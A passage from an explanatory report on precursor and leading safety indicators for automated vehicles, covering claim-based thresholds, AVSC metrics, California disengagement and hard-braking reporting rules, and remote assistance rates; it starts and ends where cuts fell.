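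|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle avoids pedestrians | Collisions with a pedestrian | Miles driven | 1 per 50 million |
| It detects them | Pedestrians detected too late for normal braking | Encounters | 3 per 100,000 |
| It predicts them | Pedestrians who step into a path that the software expected to stay clear | Encounters | 5 per 100,000 |
| It yields | Failures to give way to a pedestrian whom it detected and predicted correctly | Encounters | 2 per 100,000 |
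| It stops if it cannot yield normally | Emergency stops that end less than a metre from the pedestrian | Emergency stops for pedestrians | 1 in 20 |

The top threshold of one collision per 50 million miles is realistic in size, since Waymo's record contains one crash that injured a pedestrian per 39 million miles. The other thresholds have to be consistent with it. If the fleet has one encounter every ten miles, it has 100,000 encounters in a million miles, and the middle three thresholds together allow ten failures in that distance. That amounts to 500 failures in 50 million miles, of which only one may end in a collision, so the emergency stop has to work 499 times out of 500.

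A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have 40 of these failures weekly if it were exactly at its limits, and 12 of them would be late detections. If a release doubled the late detections to 24, the operator could see the change within about a week. Collisions would rise from one every 12.5 weeks to one every 9.6. Establishing that change from collisions alone would take about 18 years, with the same tolerance for error as in the earlier calculations. The indicators would also help locate the problem, because late detections would have doubled but failures to yield would not have.

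The last row shows a limit of the method. Measuring how often the emergency stop fails to prevent a collision would mean counting collisions, which the operator wanted to avoid, so the table uses stops that end within a metre of an obstacle. At 40 emergency stops a week, the threshold allows two of these close stops, so a change would show up in weeks. But the threshold depends on the further assumption that one close stop in 20 corresponds to one collision in 500, which the operator would have to test.

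A worse problem is that the arithmetic treats the emergency stop as a separate line of defence. Hard braking may still work if the detector detects a pedestrian late, but nothing triggers the stop if it misses the pedestrian completely. A fault that turned a few late detections into complete misses could make the top claim false while every count in the lower rows stayed within its threshold. Ratiu and colleagues make the general point that a violated SPI counts against its claim, but a claim can be false even when its SPI is not violated.

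How finely to divide the claims is also a design decision, according to Schubert and colleagues. A vehicle can't directly measure its missed detections, so Koopman suggests comparing three types of sensor and counting how often one disagrees with the other two, although this can't detect cases where all three miss the same person.

### One list for everybody

A claim tree suits one company's vehicle and is hard to compare with anybody else's. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an SAE programme that brings together carmakers, technology firms and ride-hailing companies, wanted a common list. AVSC's *Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium Publishes First Industry-Led Guidance for Measuring ADS Safety* (2021) recommends five types of measure:

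- the severity and frequency of crashes, including those with only property damage
- the severity and frequency of traffic violations for which police could issue a citation
- how well the vehicle keeps a buffer of space, the "safety envelope", around itself
- control of its motion, including sudden acceleration, braking and swerving
- the time it takes to react to another road user or an object

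The AVSC (2021) best practice separates safety outcomes (lagging indicators) from "predictive" metrics (leading indicators). It covers only managed fleets at Levels 4 and 5, and uses measures that are practical for any system "regardless of architecture".

AVSC and UL 4600 differ on that last property. AVSC's measures describe how the whole vehicle behaves, so a company can compute them for a modular system or an end-to-end network, and can compute many of them for a human driver too. None of the five would reveal the failing backup computer, a maintenance crew that skips inspections, or a detector that misses pedestrians whom the lidar then catches. Koopman's examples of SPIs, by contrast, include defect rates in maintenance and correlated failures of several sensors. AVSC's list also omits disengagements, the measure that California required companies to report at the time.

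Leveson would expect little from a general list of indicators. The petrochemical industry spent decades looking for a few leading indicators, such as maintenance backlogs or small leaks, that would work at every plant. In her view it made little progress, perhaps because no such indicators exist. Her criticism applies only partly to autonomous vehicles, because a traffic violation or a gap of half a metre is much closer to a crash than a maintenance backlog is to an explosion. AVSC also wanted something that companies, regulators and the public could all discuss, which private claim trees do not offer.

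Each measure on a common list still needs a precise definition. Smart Cities Dive reported that AVSC based its safety envelope on the habit of leaving two car lengths. Two car lengths are about 9 metres, which a car covers in 0.7 seconds at 30 mph and 0.3 seconds at 65 mph. A fixed distance that is tight in town would be dangerously short on a freeway, so a sensible threshold has to increase with speed.

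A company can use both approaches. Zoox (2026), Amazon's robotaxi company, tests its vehicle in simulated rare emergencies, where the vehicle must do at least as well as a nominal human driver. The company also tracks measures of near misses, compliance with traffic rules, and operations as part of clearing the vehicle for service.

### Updating confidence while the vehicle drives

A plain SPI is either satisfied or violated, so it doesn't distinguish a year without a violation from an hour without one, even though the year should support a claim better. Herd and Heinemann propose giving each claim a running score that rises slowly while its SPI is satisfied and drops immediately when the SPI is violated.

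They use subjective logic, a way of calculating with incomplete evidence. An "opinion" about a claim consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. (A fourth number, the base rate, is the probability to assume in the absence of evidence, here 0.5.) With *r* observations for the claim and *s* against it,

*b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

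With no evidence, uncertainty is 1, and it shrinks as observations of either sort accumulate.

Herd and Heinemann use the example of a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then add some uncertainty by hand, because the test data may not be representative. While the vehicle drives, a monitor checks ten camera frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Ten frames without a violation give an opinion with a belief of 10/12, while one violation among the ten gives a belief of 9/12 and a disbelief of 1/12.

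The update has two steps, which they write as

ω′ = ¬ω_SPI ⊠ (ω ⊕ ω_SPI),

where ω is the opinion about the claim and ω_SPI the opinion from the latest ten frames. The ⊕ operation pools the two sets of evidence, in effect by adding up the counts. The ⊠ operation then moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the disbelief in ω_SPI, and leaves uncertainty alone.

A calculation using the original test counts, without the added uncertainty, shows the reason for the second step. Pooling the evidence from a window with one violation lowers belief only from 0.9558 to 0.9555, because the window adds just ten frames to 2,440 earlier observations. If the penalty then removes one-twelfth of the belief, it falls to about 0.88, and recovery would take about 440 windows without a violation. Recovery would be faster from the actual starting opinion, which includes the added uncertainty.

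Herd and Heinemann tried the method in a driving simulator. When the detector missed several cones, probably because some hid others, belief in the claim fell and then slowly recovered. During a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty shrank. After a short night drive, much of the uncertainty remained. The score behaved as designed, but the experiment did not test whether a low score predicts accidents or whether the score gives better warnings than a simple count of violations.

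The score is also not the probability that the claim is true, and Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that the rule departs from standard Bayesian updating. On the reading used above, each clean window adds less as old evidence accumulates, but each violation still removes the same share of belief. Belief in a detector with a constant error rate would therefore eventually fall almost to zero, however small the rate. Discounting old evidence would help, but they leave that to future work.

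The method would also be harder to apply on real roads, where no simulator supplies the true position of every cone. It assumes that successive windows are independent, but a cone hidden in one window is often still hidden in the next. A high score for cones would not have ruled out Waymo's entries into freeway construction zones, because the vehicles may have detected every cone without interpreting them correctly.

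### Hard cases

If an operator sees late detections rise from 12 to 20 a week and then sets the threshold at 25, the claim passes without having been tested. Something similar happened before the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. The plant stopped refrigerating its tanks of toxic methyl isocyanate, most likely to save money, and staff raised the alarm's temperature threshold to match the warmer tanks. Leveson notes that this removed any chance of an early warning.

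The usual remedy is to fix the threshold in advance. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a template for arguing that a system is still safe after an update, and one of its conditions is that the indicators stay within "pre-declared acceptance bounds". The bounds can come from outside the fleet's own data. AVSC (2023) describes how to derive them from how competent people drive. This could work for following distances but not for a detector's error rate, because human drivers have no comparable figure. To set a bound on the error rate, a developer has to work backwards from the top claim, as in the pedestrian example.

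Developers should still be allowed to move a threshold, because UL 4600 itself calls for recalibration and requires them to consider after each software update whether their SPIs need to change. This differs from Bhopal if the new threshold has a reason other than the wish to pass and the old result stays on record as a violation. UL 4600 also requires developers to link SPI data to the version that produced them, which makes an undisclosed change easier to spot.

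An indicator that nobody has linked to harm cannot be an SPI by Koopman's definition. Excluding it has practical benefits, since such indicators waste effort and draw attention away from real hazards, as the European Commission's Joint Research Centre points out in its guidance on industrial safety. But Leveson observes that the warning signs of major accidents often look like noise until afterwards. If a detector's classification of an object flickers between "pedestrian" and "signpost" for half a second, the flicker may harm nobody for years, but it may also be the first sign of something the detector cannot handle. UL 4600 allows for this by having developers use data from outside their SPIs to improve the SPIs' predictions. A sensible operator would keep recording the flicker and try to find out what it leads to, but not yet let it block a release.

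Hazards for which nobody wrote a claim are the hardest to monitor, because no indicator exists for them. No row of the pedestrian table would have flagged Waymo's school-bus failure. When a vehicle drives past a stopped bus and no child is crossing, there is no encounter, late detection or failure to yield to record. AVSC's cruder list would have caught the failure, since passing the bus is a citable violation whether or not anyone is in the road. This is a good argument for keeping some general indicators alongside the specific ones, because the general ones do not depend on the developer having thought of the hazard.

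Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators themselves with what they call meta-SPIs. One records any loss that occurred when no lower-level SPI had been violated, which means there was no warning from the set. Another records any failure of a high-level claim when nothing beneath it had failed. Both reveal a gap only after something has gone wrong, though this need not involve an injury if the high-level claim is about near misses or traffic law.

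Koopman would also count surprises, meaning situations not anticipated in the requirements, and wait until they become rare before deploying. Surprises that are rare in testing can still be frequent across a large fleet. If 100,000 hours of testing bring no surprises, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 per 100,000 hours. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week at an average of 15 mph drives for about 267,000 hours, so it could still meet up to about eight surprises a week. The count is informative only if staff investigate odd but harmless behaviour, because it also falls when they stop looking.

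## Driver takeovers and disengagement rates

Takeovers by human drivers have the longest public record of any precursor event in automated driving. From January 2016, companies testing self-driving vehicles on California's roads had to report annually how often automated operation ended in a disengagement, and journalists ranked the companies by the results. In April 2026 the California DMV abolished these reports, which had failed to provide "meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

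Much of the trouble arose because the reports mixed four different events. A test vehicle with a driver at the wheel might come up behind a cyclist.

- The system detects a fault, such as a lost connection to its backup computer, and sounds an alarm for the driver to take over.
- The system detects nothing wrong but steers too close to the cyclist, and the driver grabs the wheel to prevent a collision.
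- The system would probably leave enough room, but the driver takes over to be on the safe side, or out of courtesy, or to stop for lunch.
- The test plan tells the driver to take over at this point, because the engineers only wanted to test the previous junction.

An alarm shows that the vehicle's self-checks have detected a problem, but it reveals little about machine-learning components, whose errors usually raise no fault. A driver intervention that prevents a collision is a precursor event in the full sense and can expose those errors. A precautionary intervention mostly reflects the driver's instructions and confidence in the vehicle, and a planned one is unrelated to safety.

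Drivers find it hard to tell a necessary intervention from a cautious one. A car at 30 mph travels 13 metres every second, so a driver who waits one second to see whether the software will brake has 13 metres less in which to stop. Companies therefore tell their drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt. Analysts later assess whether the takeover was necessary, though sometimes they can only guess.

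### What the companies filed

California's rule was meant to exclude routine disengagements. A company had to report a disengagement if a failure of the technology was detected, or if safety required the test driver to take control immediately. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) quotes the definition, which also covered driverless test vehicles.

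Seven companies filed the first reports. Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo at the end of 2016, reported by far the most driving, with 424,331 miles on public roads between 24 September 2014 and 30 November 2015. In those 14 months, its system detected 272 technology failures that required the driver to take over immediately, and drivers took over another 69 times for safety reasons, according to Automotive Fleet's *Google's Self-Driving Software Still Learning* (2016). Google attributed the failure alerts mainly to problems such as a broken wire between the main and backup systems, or odd readings from the sensors that measure acceleration and position.

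Fortune (2016) reported that detected failures in Google's self-driving cars fell from one per 785 miles at the end of 2014 to one per 5,318 miles at the end of 2015, which Google presented as progress. John Simpson of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog used the same filing to argue that a car still needed a steering wheel and a driver, because the technology had "failed and handed control to the driver 272 times" (Consumer Watchdog's *The Most Common Reasons Real Drivers Seize Control Of A Google Self-Driving Car*).

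The following year the company reported 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles. Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning* (2017) describes this as a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 per thousand miles. The old rate would have produced about 511 disengagements over the same distance, so chance can't explain the difference. The late 2015 figure of 5,318 miles per disengagement counted only failures that the system had detected, while the new rate also includes interventions by drivers. The new rate of about one per 5,100 miles therefore doesn't mean there was no improvement after late 2015.

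Totals for the whole industry were misleading. From September 2014 to November 2018, test vehicles in California drove 3.67 million miles and disengaged 159,840 times, or about once every 23 miles. Two companies accounted for about 147,000 of those disengagements. If their disengagements were excluded but their miles were still counted, the average would be one per 286 miles.

The reports also left out a growing share of the driving because they covered only vehicles on testing permits. Waymo drove 32.3 million miles with passengers in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, and its commercial permit did not require disengagement reports.

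### Two studies of the reports

In *Analysis of Autopilot Disengagements Occurring During Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Lv, Cao and colleagues (2018) at Cranfield University and Jaguar Land Rover analysed the first filings. They called a disengagement "passive" if the system had detected a failure and "active" if the driver had acted without an alarm. They then sorted the causes and calculated the miles driven per disengagement. Google averaged 1,244 miles and five other companies averaged between 1.5 and 57. Tesla reported no disengagements because it had not tested on public streets.

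Software, a broad category covering everything from perception to vehicle control, caused more than 80% of Google's passive disengagements and more than 75% of its active ones. Another 2018 analysis, discussed in a later section, attributed most disengagements to machine learning. Google's passive disengagements fell sharply after April 2015, but the number of active ones that Lv and colleagues traced to software did not clearly fall while the cars drove more. The researchers concluded that developers fix the detectable failures first and are left with harder problems of judgement in traffic. This is plausible and fits what later reports show about who initiates disengagements.

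Their use of miles per disengagement to measure a system's maturity is less convincing. They set the boundary between an early and an advanced system at 2,000 miles per disengagement, without testing whether vehicles above it crash less. The rate also depends on how it is calculated. They give Google's rate for the last quarter of 2014 as one disengagement per 744 miles, which is the average of three monthly figures. Dividing the quarter's total miles by its total disengagements gives one per 593 miles.

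The raw data also contained odd values. The times one company reported for drivers to regain control included 29, 737 and 14,284 seconds, the last of which is nearly four hours. Lv and colleagues discarded all three. Another company recorded zero seconds for every driver intervention.

The US Department of Transportation studied the disengagement reports for 2022 and 2023 in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024). The study began with 14,778 disengagements, which companies had described in only 542 different ways. The researchers read each description, assigned it to a cause, and counted how many disengagements shared it. They also trained language models on the 2022 descriptions and tested them on the 2023 descriptions to see whether software could do the sorting in future.

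Drivers initiated an average of 86% of the disengagements over the two years, compared with 20% in Google's first filing. The later reports therefore depended mostly on what drivers noticed and how cautious they were. The companies and vehicles are different, so the increase is not a trend in any one system.

| Cause | Share of reports, 2022 | Share of reports, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 30% | 9% |
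| Perception | 21% | 12% |
| Prediction | 19% | 30% |
| System hardware and software | 11% | 24% |
| Localization | 11% | 6% |
| Control | 6% | 17% |

The mix of companies filing reports changed between 2022 and 2023, so these figures don't show that the industry had largely solved planning in a year. Some companies stopped testing, and others started. Apple filed 73% of all reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023, so the 2022 totals mostly reflect its test programme. Bosch filed no reports in 2022 but supplied 45% of the distinct descriptions in 2023, most of them about vehicle control. Khan and colleagues add that their categories generally describe what the system did badly, such as misjudging another car's path, rather than the root cause.

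### Why the rate misleads

Suppose a vehicle drives 10,000 miles and has 2 alarms, 3 interventions that prevented harm, 25 cautious interventions and 20 planned ones. The company would report one disengagement per 200 miles if it counted all 50 events, but one per 2,000 miles for the same driving if it counted only the alarms and the interventions that prevented harm.

Khan and colleagues found that each company had its own definition of a reportable disengagement. Some companies included planned tests, which the rule did not require companies to report, and an earlier study that Khan and colleagues review, covering reports from 2014 to 2018, had to remove them. Waymo, by contrast, left out disengagements where its simulations showed that nothing bad would have happened.

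The type of road affects the takeover rate just as much. If a vehicle needs a takeover every 500 miles on city streets and every 5,000 miles on freeways, a company that moves three-quarters of its testing from streets to freeways will see its average distance between takeovers rise from 500 to about 1,540 miles. Streets accounted for about 60% of the disengagements with a listed location in the reports for 2022 and 24% in those for 2023. Without mileage for each type of road, nobody outside the companies could tell how much of any change in the rate came from a change in where the companies tested.

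A company can lower its disengagement rate by improving its software or by telling its drivers to wait a little longer before they intervene. The second is easier but dangerous. Google seemed aware of this problem in its first filing, which stated that its objective was "not to minimize disengages" but to gather data safely. A year later, the company was publicising a "four-fold improvement" in the same number. That improvement may well have been real, but a regulator that publishes such rates and a press that ranks companies by them reward reckless companies over cautious ones. Philip Koopman argued in 2019 that disengagements were the wrong metric for testing.

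### One operator, one route

Takeovers can still be used as an indicator within a single test programme. If the route, the definition of a takeover and the drivers' instructions stay the same, most of the objections above no longer apply, and a change in the takeover rate is probably due at least partly to the vehicle.

*Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a field test from the Technical University of Munich. A converted Volkswagen van running the open-source driving software Autoware drove a fixed suburban route of up to 9.9 km, with a safety driver at the wheel. Over four days in September 2025, the van completed 26 rides totalling 236 km and had 30 disengagements, or one every 7.9 km.

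The 30 disengagements were classified by severity as well as cause. The five severity levels were critical failure, where an accident was highly probable without the takeover; precautionary takeover, where the system was misbehaving but would probably have recovered; violation of traffic law without immediate danger; deadlock, where the van had stopped safely but could not continue; and unnecessary intervention. Perception problems caused 12 of the disengagements and planning problems caused 8. In one case, the software lost track of a bus directly ahead and the van began to accelerate towards it. In three others, the software misread a red light as green or switched off.

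The van passed 312 of the 316 traffic lights on its rides without a disengagement, a success rate of 98.7%. Traffic lights alone still led to a takeover about every 59 km, even though 98.7% would look good as a score on a test dataset.

With one disengagement every 7.9 km, detecting a doubled rate takes little driving. By the same calculation as for other precursors, it takes the distance that would produce about nine disengagements at the old rate, which here is 71 km, or eight rides. In practice it would take more, because disengagements are not independent. For example, six of the 30 were deadlocks behind vehicles parked in the lane on the last part of the route, and one badly parked van can block every ride in an afternoon.

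Drivers' behaviour can also change while the software stays the same. Six of the 30 interventions were unnecessary, five of them made as the van approached an object it had detected. If the drivers had grown to trust the van and stopped making these six, the rate would have fallen by 20%. A careful programme would have somebody review every takeover, and would not tell the reviewer or the drivers which software was running.

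Outsiders should be wary even of trends in a single company's disengagement rate. Google reported 51 disengagements in April 2015 and 13 in May, while driving more miles, so its rate fell by almost 80%. The drop could be due to new software, different routes or a change in what the company counted, and outsiders cannot tell which from the monthly totals alone.

### What would have happened without the takeover

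Many takeovers are unnecessary, so engineers try to work out which ones were needed, usually by counterfactual simulation. They take the log of the event, delete the driver's intervention, and let the driving software continue in a simulated copy of the scene. If the simulated vehicle hits something, the takeover probably prevented a crash. They can also vary the speeds and positions of the other road users. Waymo said in 2017 that it created hundreds and sometimes thousands of scenarios from a single disengagement.

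Google concluded that 13 of the 69 driver interventions in its first filing would probably have ended in a crash if the driver had not taken over. The 13 are a much better precursor count than the 69 because interventions differ in how close they came to a crash, which is also why nuclear analysts weight their events instead of just adding them up. Google also reported that its cars drove more than 230,000 miles between April and November 2015 without another such event. At the average rate for the whole reporting period, one per 33,000 miles, about 7 would be expected over that distance, and the chance of none is about one in a thousand. Google picked out this stretch after seeing the results, which weakens the evidence somewhat, but the improvement was probably real. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate during the stretch is still about one per 77,000 miles.

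An estimate of what would have happened without the driver's takeover is only as accurate as the simulation behind it, and the behaviour of other people is especially hard to simulate. Once the simulated car does something the real car did not do, the recorded movements of everybody else no longer fit. A cyclist who swerved because the driver braked might otherwise have gone straight on. The software has to predict how people would have reacted, and a model that makes them too alert or too cooperative will show near misses where there would have been crashes.

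Perception errors can make a necessary takeover look unnecessary in simulation. Some simulations of what would have happened without the takeover start from the list of objects the vehicle detected. If the detector missed a pedestrian, the simulation leaves the pedestrian out and shows no collision, even though the driver may have prevented one. Engineers can avoid this by having people or a separate system label the scene from the raw sensor data, but they must either do this for every takeover or have reason to suspect that the detector missed something.

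Despite these problems, counterfactual simulation is very useful for ranking takeovers internally. Using it to filter what the public sees is much harder to defend, because the company that benefits from a low count also builds the model that produces it. Google's first filing avoided this difficulty by giving the counts both before and after simulation, 69 and 13, so anyone who distrusted the simulation could use the larger one.

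### The replacement in California

The DMV originally meant to keep disengagement reports and included them in its April 2025 proposal. Companies collectively objected to expanding the reports, arguing that other measures were more directly connected to safety and that disengagements were often discretionary or routine. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records that the department had agreed to replace the reports by December. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the final rules on 28 April.

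The industry had an obvious interest in filing fewer reports, but independent critics had made similar complaints for years. In its version of the argument, the DMV wrote that the old rule had required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including precautionary and routine ones. The old definition was narrower than that, and the DMV was describing how some companies applied it. The department could also have responded to inconsistent reports by tightening the definition and enforcing it.

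For tests with a driver, the new rules require monthly reports of each takeover in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road. The failure is a malfunction in the automated driving system or another part of the vehicle that prevents the system from reliably performing its part of that work on a sustained basis. It includes situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited". Operators of driverless test vehicles report immobilizations instead, and both groups report hard braking.

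The reporting requirements now fix several of the old problems. Each report of a system failure must give the time, the coordinates to about 11 metres, and a cause from a fixed list, with an explanation that a non-technical person can follow. Companies must also report each test vehicle's monthly automated mileage, so failure rates can be calculated. They must report every such failure "irrespective of the results of simulations", so they can no longer use simulations to filter their reports, as Waymo did.

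It is hard to decide whether a confident but wrong output from a learned component counts as a failure. For example, a detector may classify a red light as green, and the car drives on until the test driver brakes. The network has processed the image as it was trained to do and produced a wrong answer, although no component has broken.

Safety engineers commonly distinguish between a fault, where something stops working as designed, and an insufficiency, where it works as designed but the design is not good enough. The DMV's own definition of a safety case lists them separately, as functional safety and safety of the intended function. "Malfunction" sounds like a fault, so a company's lawyer could reasonably conclude that the red light need not be reported.

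There are also good arguments for a broad reading. A system that misreads one light in a hundred is not performing the driving task reliably on a sustained basis, whatever the reason. "Degraded" performance is a broad phrase, and the listed causes include weather, construction and the actions of other road users, none of which is a fault in the narrow sense. The DMV also said it wanted to capture safety-critical failures, and driving through a red light is surely one. The broad reading seems to fit the rule's purpose better, but the text is inconclusive.

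How a company interprets the California rule can greatly affect which disengagements it reports. One study that Khan and colleagues summarise attributed 69% of more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021 to insufficiencies and 14% to faults. The Munich disengagements show what each interpretation could leave out.

| Reason for the takeover | Events | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
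| Connection between software and vehicle failed | 3 | Report | Report |
| Position estimate drifted by about 2 metres | 1 | Report | Report |
| Software lost track of an object | 8 | Omit | Report |
| Software misread a traffic light | 4 | Omit | Report |
| Planning did not allow for a hidden vehicle | 2 | Omit | Report |
| Van stuck behind parked vehicles | 6 | Omit | Report |
| Driver intervened unnecessarily | 6 | Omit | Omit |
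| Total reported | 30 | 4 | 24 |

Under a narrow reading of the reporting rule, a company would report a connection that failed while a van was stopped at a traffic light, but not misread red lights. Two companies that interpret the rule differently could report rates six times apart for the same driving. The DMV can request up to 30 seconds of sensor data and video from before an event, but only if it knows the event happened.

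### Takeovers by ordinary owners

Cars with Level 2 systems produce far more takeovers than any test fleet, because their owners have to supervise all the time. California's reports never covered them, since the rules apply only to Levels 3 to 5. Manufacturers can record when a driver brakes, steers or switches the system off, but they can't ask every owner why. In a log, a takeover by an owner leaving the freeway to buy petrol looks much the same as one by an owner frustrated with the software.

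Some interventions don't end automated operation. The Tesla drivers who complained of sudden braking usually pressed the accelerator and carried on, so a count of disengagements would have missed most of those events.

Independent tests give a rough idea of how often drivers take over. In 2024, drivers from AMCI Testing intervened more than 75 times in just over 1,000 miles with Tesla's Full Self-Driving, or about once every 13 miles. Tesla has replaced that software many times since, and the figure depends on the testers' judgement of when to step in. Owners also pool their records on websites, but volunteers may not drive like other owners or agree on what counts as a critical intervention.

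The worst problem with using owners' takeovers as an indicator is that owners may not be watching the road. Google's test drivers responded to an alarm in 0.84 seconds on average, but Lv and colleagues warn that trained drivers who are expecting a failure are a poor guide to how quickly other people will react. As a car becomes more reliable, its owner has less to correct and may start to look away. Takeovers then fall partly because the software has improved and partly because the owner misses errors, and those missed errors make the car more dangerous. A manufacturer that wants to use takeovers as a leading indicator also needs to measure where drivers are looking, and to compare takeovers only among drivers who were watching the road.

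### When the vehicle asks for help

Once a fleet has no drivers, its takeover rate is zero by definition. The nearest equivalent is a vehicle's request for remote assistance.

The best-known figures on remote assistance come from Cruise. In November 2023, a month after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, *The New York Times* reported that Cruise's staff had to assist its vehicles every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive, replied that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time. He added that cars often sent a request before it was certain that they needed help, and that many requests took only seconds to resolve.

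A request for help every 4 miles is compatible with assistance taking up only 3% of a car's time, although the first figure makes the car sound much less autonomous. At an average of 10 mph, the car would request help every 24 minutes, and each session would last about 43 seconds. Judging the risk also requires knowing what the requests were for, because confirming that a lane is closed is very different from finding a way out of a junction with traffic approaching.

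Current operators have disclosed more about remote assistance staffing than about requests for help. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time, for a fleet of around 3,000 vehicles. If each assistant helps one vehicle at a time, at most about 2.3% of the fleet can receive help at once. This limit does not measure how often vehicles request help, how long they wait, or how often the advice is wrong.

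Even a published request rate would need careful interpretation, because developers choose how uncertain a vehicle must be before it requests help. They can halve the number of requests by raising that threshold, without making the vehicle drive any better. The same temptation exists with disengagement rates, which developers can lower by telling test drivers to intervene less. Requests also share the main weakness of alarms, which is that a vehicle does not send one when it is confident but wrong.

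Many requests can also arrive at once. When a power cut in San Francisco left traffic signals dark in December 2025, Waymo's vehicles sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, and some vehicles waited in the road for an answer. A monthly average would have hidden this backlog, so an operator should also track the longest waits and the largest number of vehicles waiting at the same time.

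California now requires companies that apply to test without a driver to describe what triggers a request for remote assistance, how quickly staff respond, and the average and maximum delay on the connection. An immobilization report must state whether anyone tried remote assistance first. But the new monthly reports, as the California State Assembly lists them, do not include the number of requests. If a remote assistant gets a stopped vehicle moving again before anyone has to drive or retrieve it, the reports need not include the event.

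## Emergency stops, hard braking and stalled vehicles

A driverless vehicle deals with most dangers by braking, so emergency stops are an obvious event to count. They are more frequent than crashes, and the vehicle records its own deceleration, so the count does not depend on a test driver's caution. But the count mixes good driving with bad, because it includes stops that may save a life as well as stops made for no reason.

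### Why the deceleration record is not enough

Suppose a robotaxi slows from 40 to 20 mph in a second and a half. Any of these could have happened:

- A child ran out from between parked vans, and the vehicle braked as soon as the child came into view (a justified stop).
- Steam rose from a manhole, and the detector reported an obstacle (a false stop).
- A pedestrian had been crossing in plain view for four seconds, but the detector missed them until the last moment (a late stop).
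- The main computer stopped responding, and the backup brought the vehicle to a halt (a fallback stop).

A fallback stop leaves a fault code and is often gentler than a justified, late or false stop. Those three can all produce the same deceleration curve with no fault code. A justified stop is what a good driver would have done, while a late stop is a near miss caused by a perception failure. If a new release replaced ten false stops a week with ten late ones, the weekly count would stay the same, but the danger to pedestrians would rise.

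To tell one kind of stop from another, the operator has to store the context of each stop, including several seconds of raw sensor data from before the braking, the objects the software reported and when, the paths it predicted for them, any fault codes, and the distance to the vehicle behind. The most useful comparison is between when an object first became visible and when the software first reported it. The vehicle can't make that comparison itself, so a reviewer or a separate model has to go back through the raw data.

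### California's thresholds

California's 2026 rules include a numerical definition of hard braking. Under California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must report a braking event if all of these are true:

- The automated driving system brakes at more than 5 m/s² (about half the acceleration of gravity) for at least 0.5 seconds.
- The braking reduces the vehicle's speed by 3 m/s (6.7 mph) or more.
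- The vehicle is in autonomous mode on a public road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph.

The second condition excludes the briefest events, since half a second of braking at 5 m/s² reduces speed by only 2.5 m/s. The third excludes far more events, including an emergency stop for a child on a typical residential street, because the usual speed limit in Californian residential and business districts is 25 mph.

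The deceleration threshold is also fairly high. A car that lost 10 mph in one second, or 20 mph in three, would average less than 5 m/s². Many of the Tesla complaints describe braking of about that strength. The rule would not cover those cars, because they are Level 2, but a robotaxi could brake about as hard for shadows without reaching the threshold.

Each report must include the type of object the system perceived, its distance and closing speed when braking began, the speed lost, and the highest braking rate. An analyst can use the distance *r* and closing speed *c* to calculate the braking rate needed to avoid the object, which is *c*²/2*r* if the object's own speed stays constant. A car approaching a stationary object at 18 m/s (40 mph) needs to brake at 2.7 m/s² if it starts braking 60 metres away, and at 6.5 m/s² if it starts 25 metres away. A hard stop that began at 60 metres was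 probably harsher than necessary, while one that began at 25 metres was necessary if the object was real.

But the form records what the system perceived, which may differ from what was there. One of the form's options is "no recognized object", which will identify some false stops. But if the detector mistakes steam for a pedestrian, the company will correctly report that the system braked for a vulnerable road user, and the stop will look justified. A reported distance of 25 metres could describe either a child who ran out or an adult whom the detector missed for three seconds. The rules let the department request sensor data about a collision or a system failure, but the section on braking has no such clause. The department would have to use its general power to request information about incidents.

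The rules treat stalled vehicles separately and count an immobilization of any length if someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The report must state how many minutes the vehicle stood still, whether it was on rail tracks, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or a police or fire station, whether it interfered with an emergency scene, and whether another of the company's vehicles had stalled within 50 metres. The form lists a command from a remote assistant as one way the vehicle got moving again, although the definition seems to exclude vehicles that need only advice.

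The duties depend on the permit. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the rules for commercial service.

| Event | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Commercial service, Levels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No regular report |
| Immobilization | Not applicable | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

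A company applying for a commercial permit must submit its hard-braking events from the previous 12 months. Once it has the permit, it no longer has to report them regularly for its commercial fleet, although a successful company does most of its driving after that point. If a software release doubled false stops in a commercial fleet, the increase would therefore not appear in any regular braking report to the state.

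### False stops and missed hazards

Obstacle detection is never certain, so developers have to decide how much evidence the vehicle needs before it brakes hard. Any threshold produces some errors. The journalist Timothy Lee, quoted in Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018), said that the more cautious the software is, the more often the car will "slam on its brakes unnecessarily".

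This affects a count of stops. In an invented example, a fleet meets 100 real emergencies over some distance, along with 100,000 harmless things that look a little like obstacles, such as steam, plastic bags and reflections. The developer can choose between two settings.

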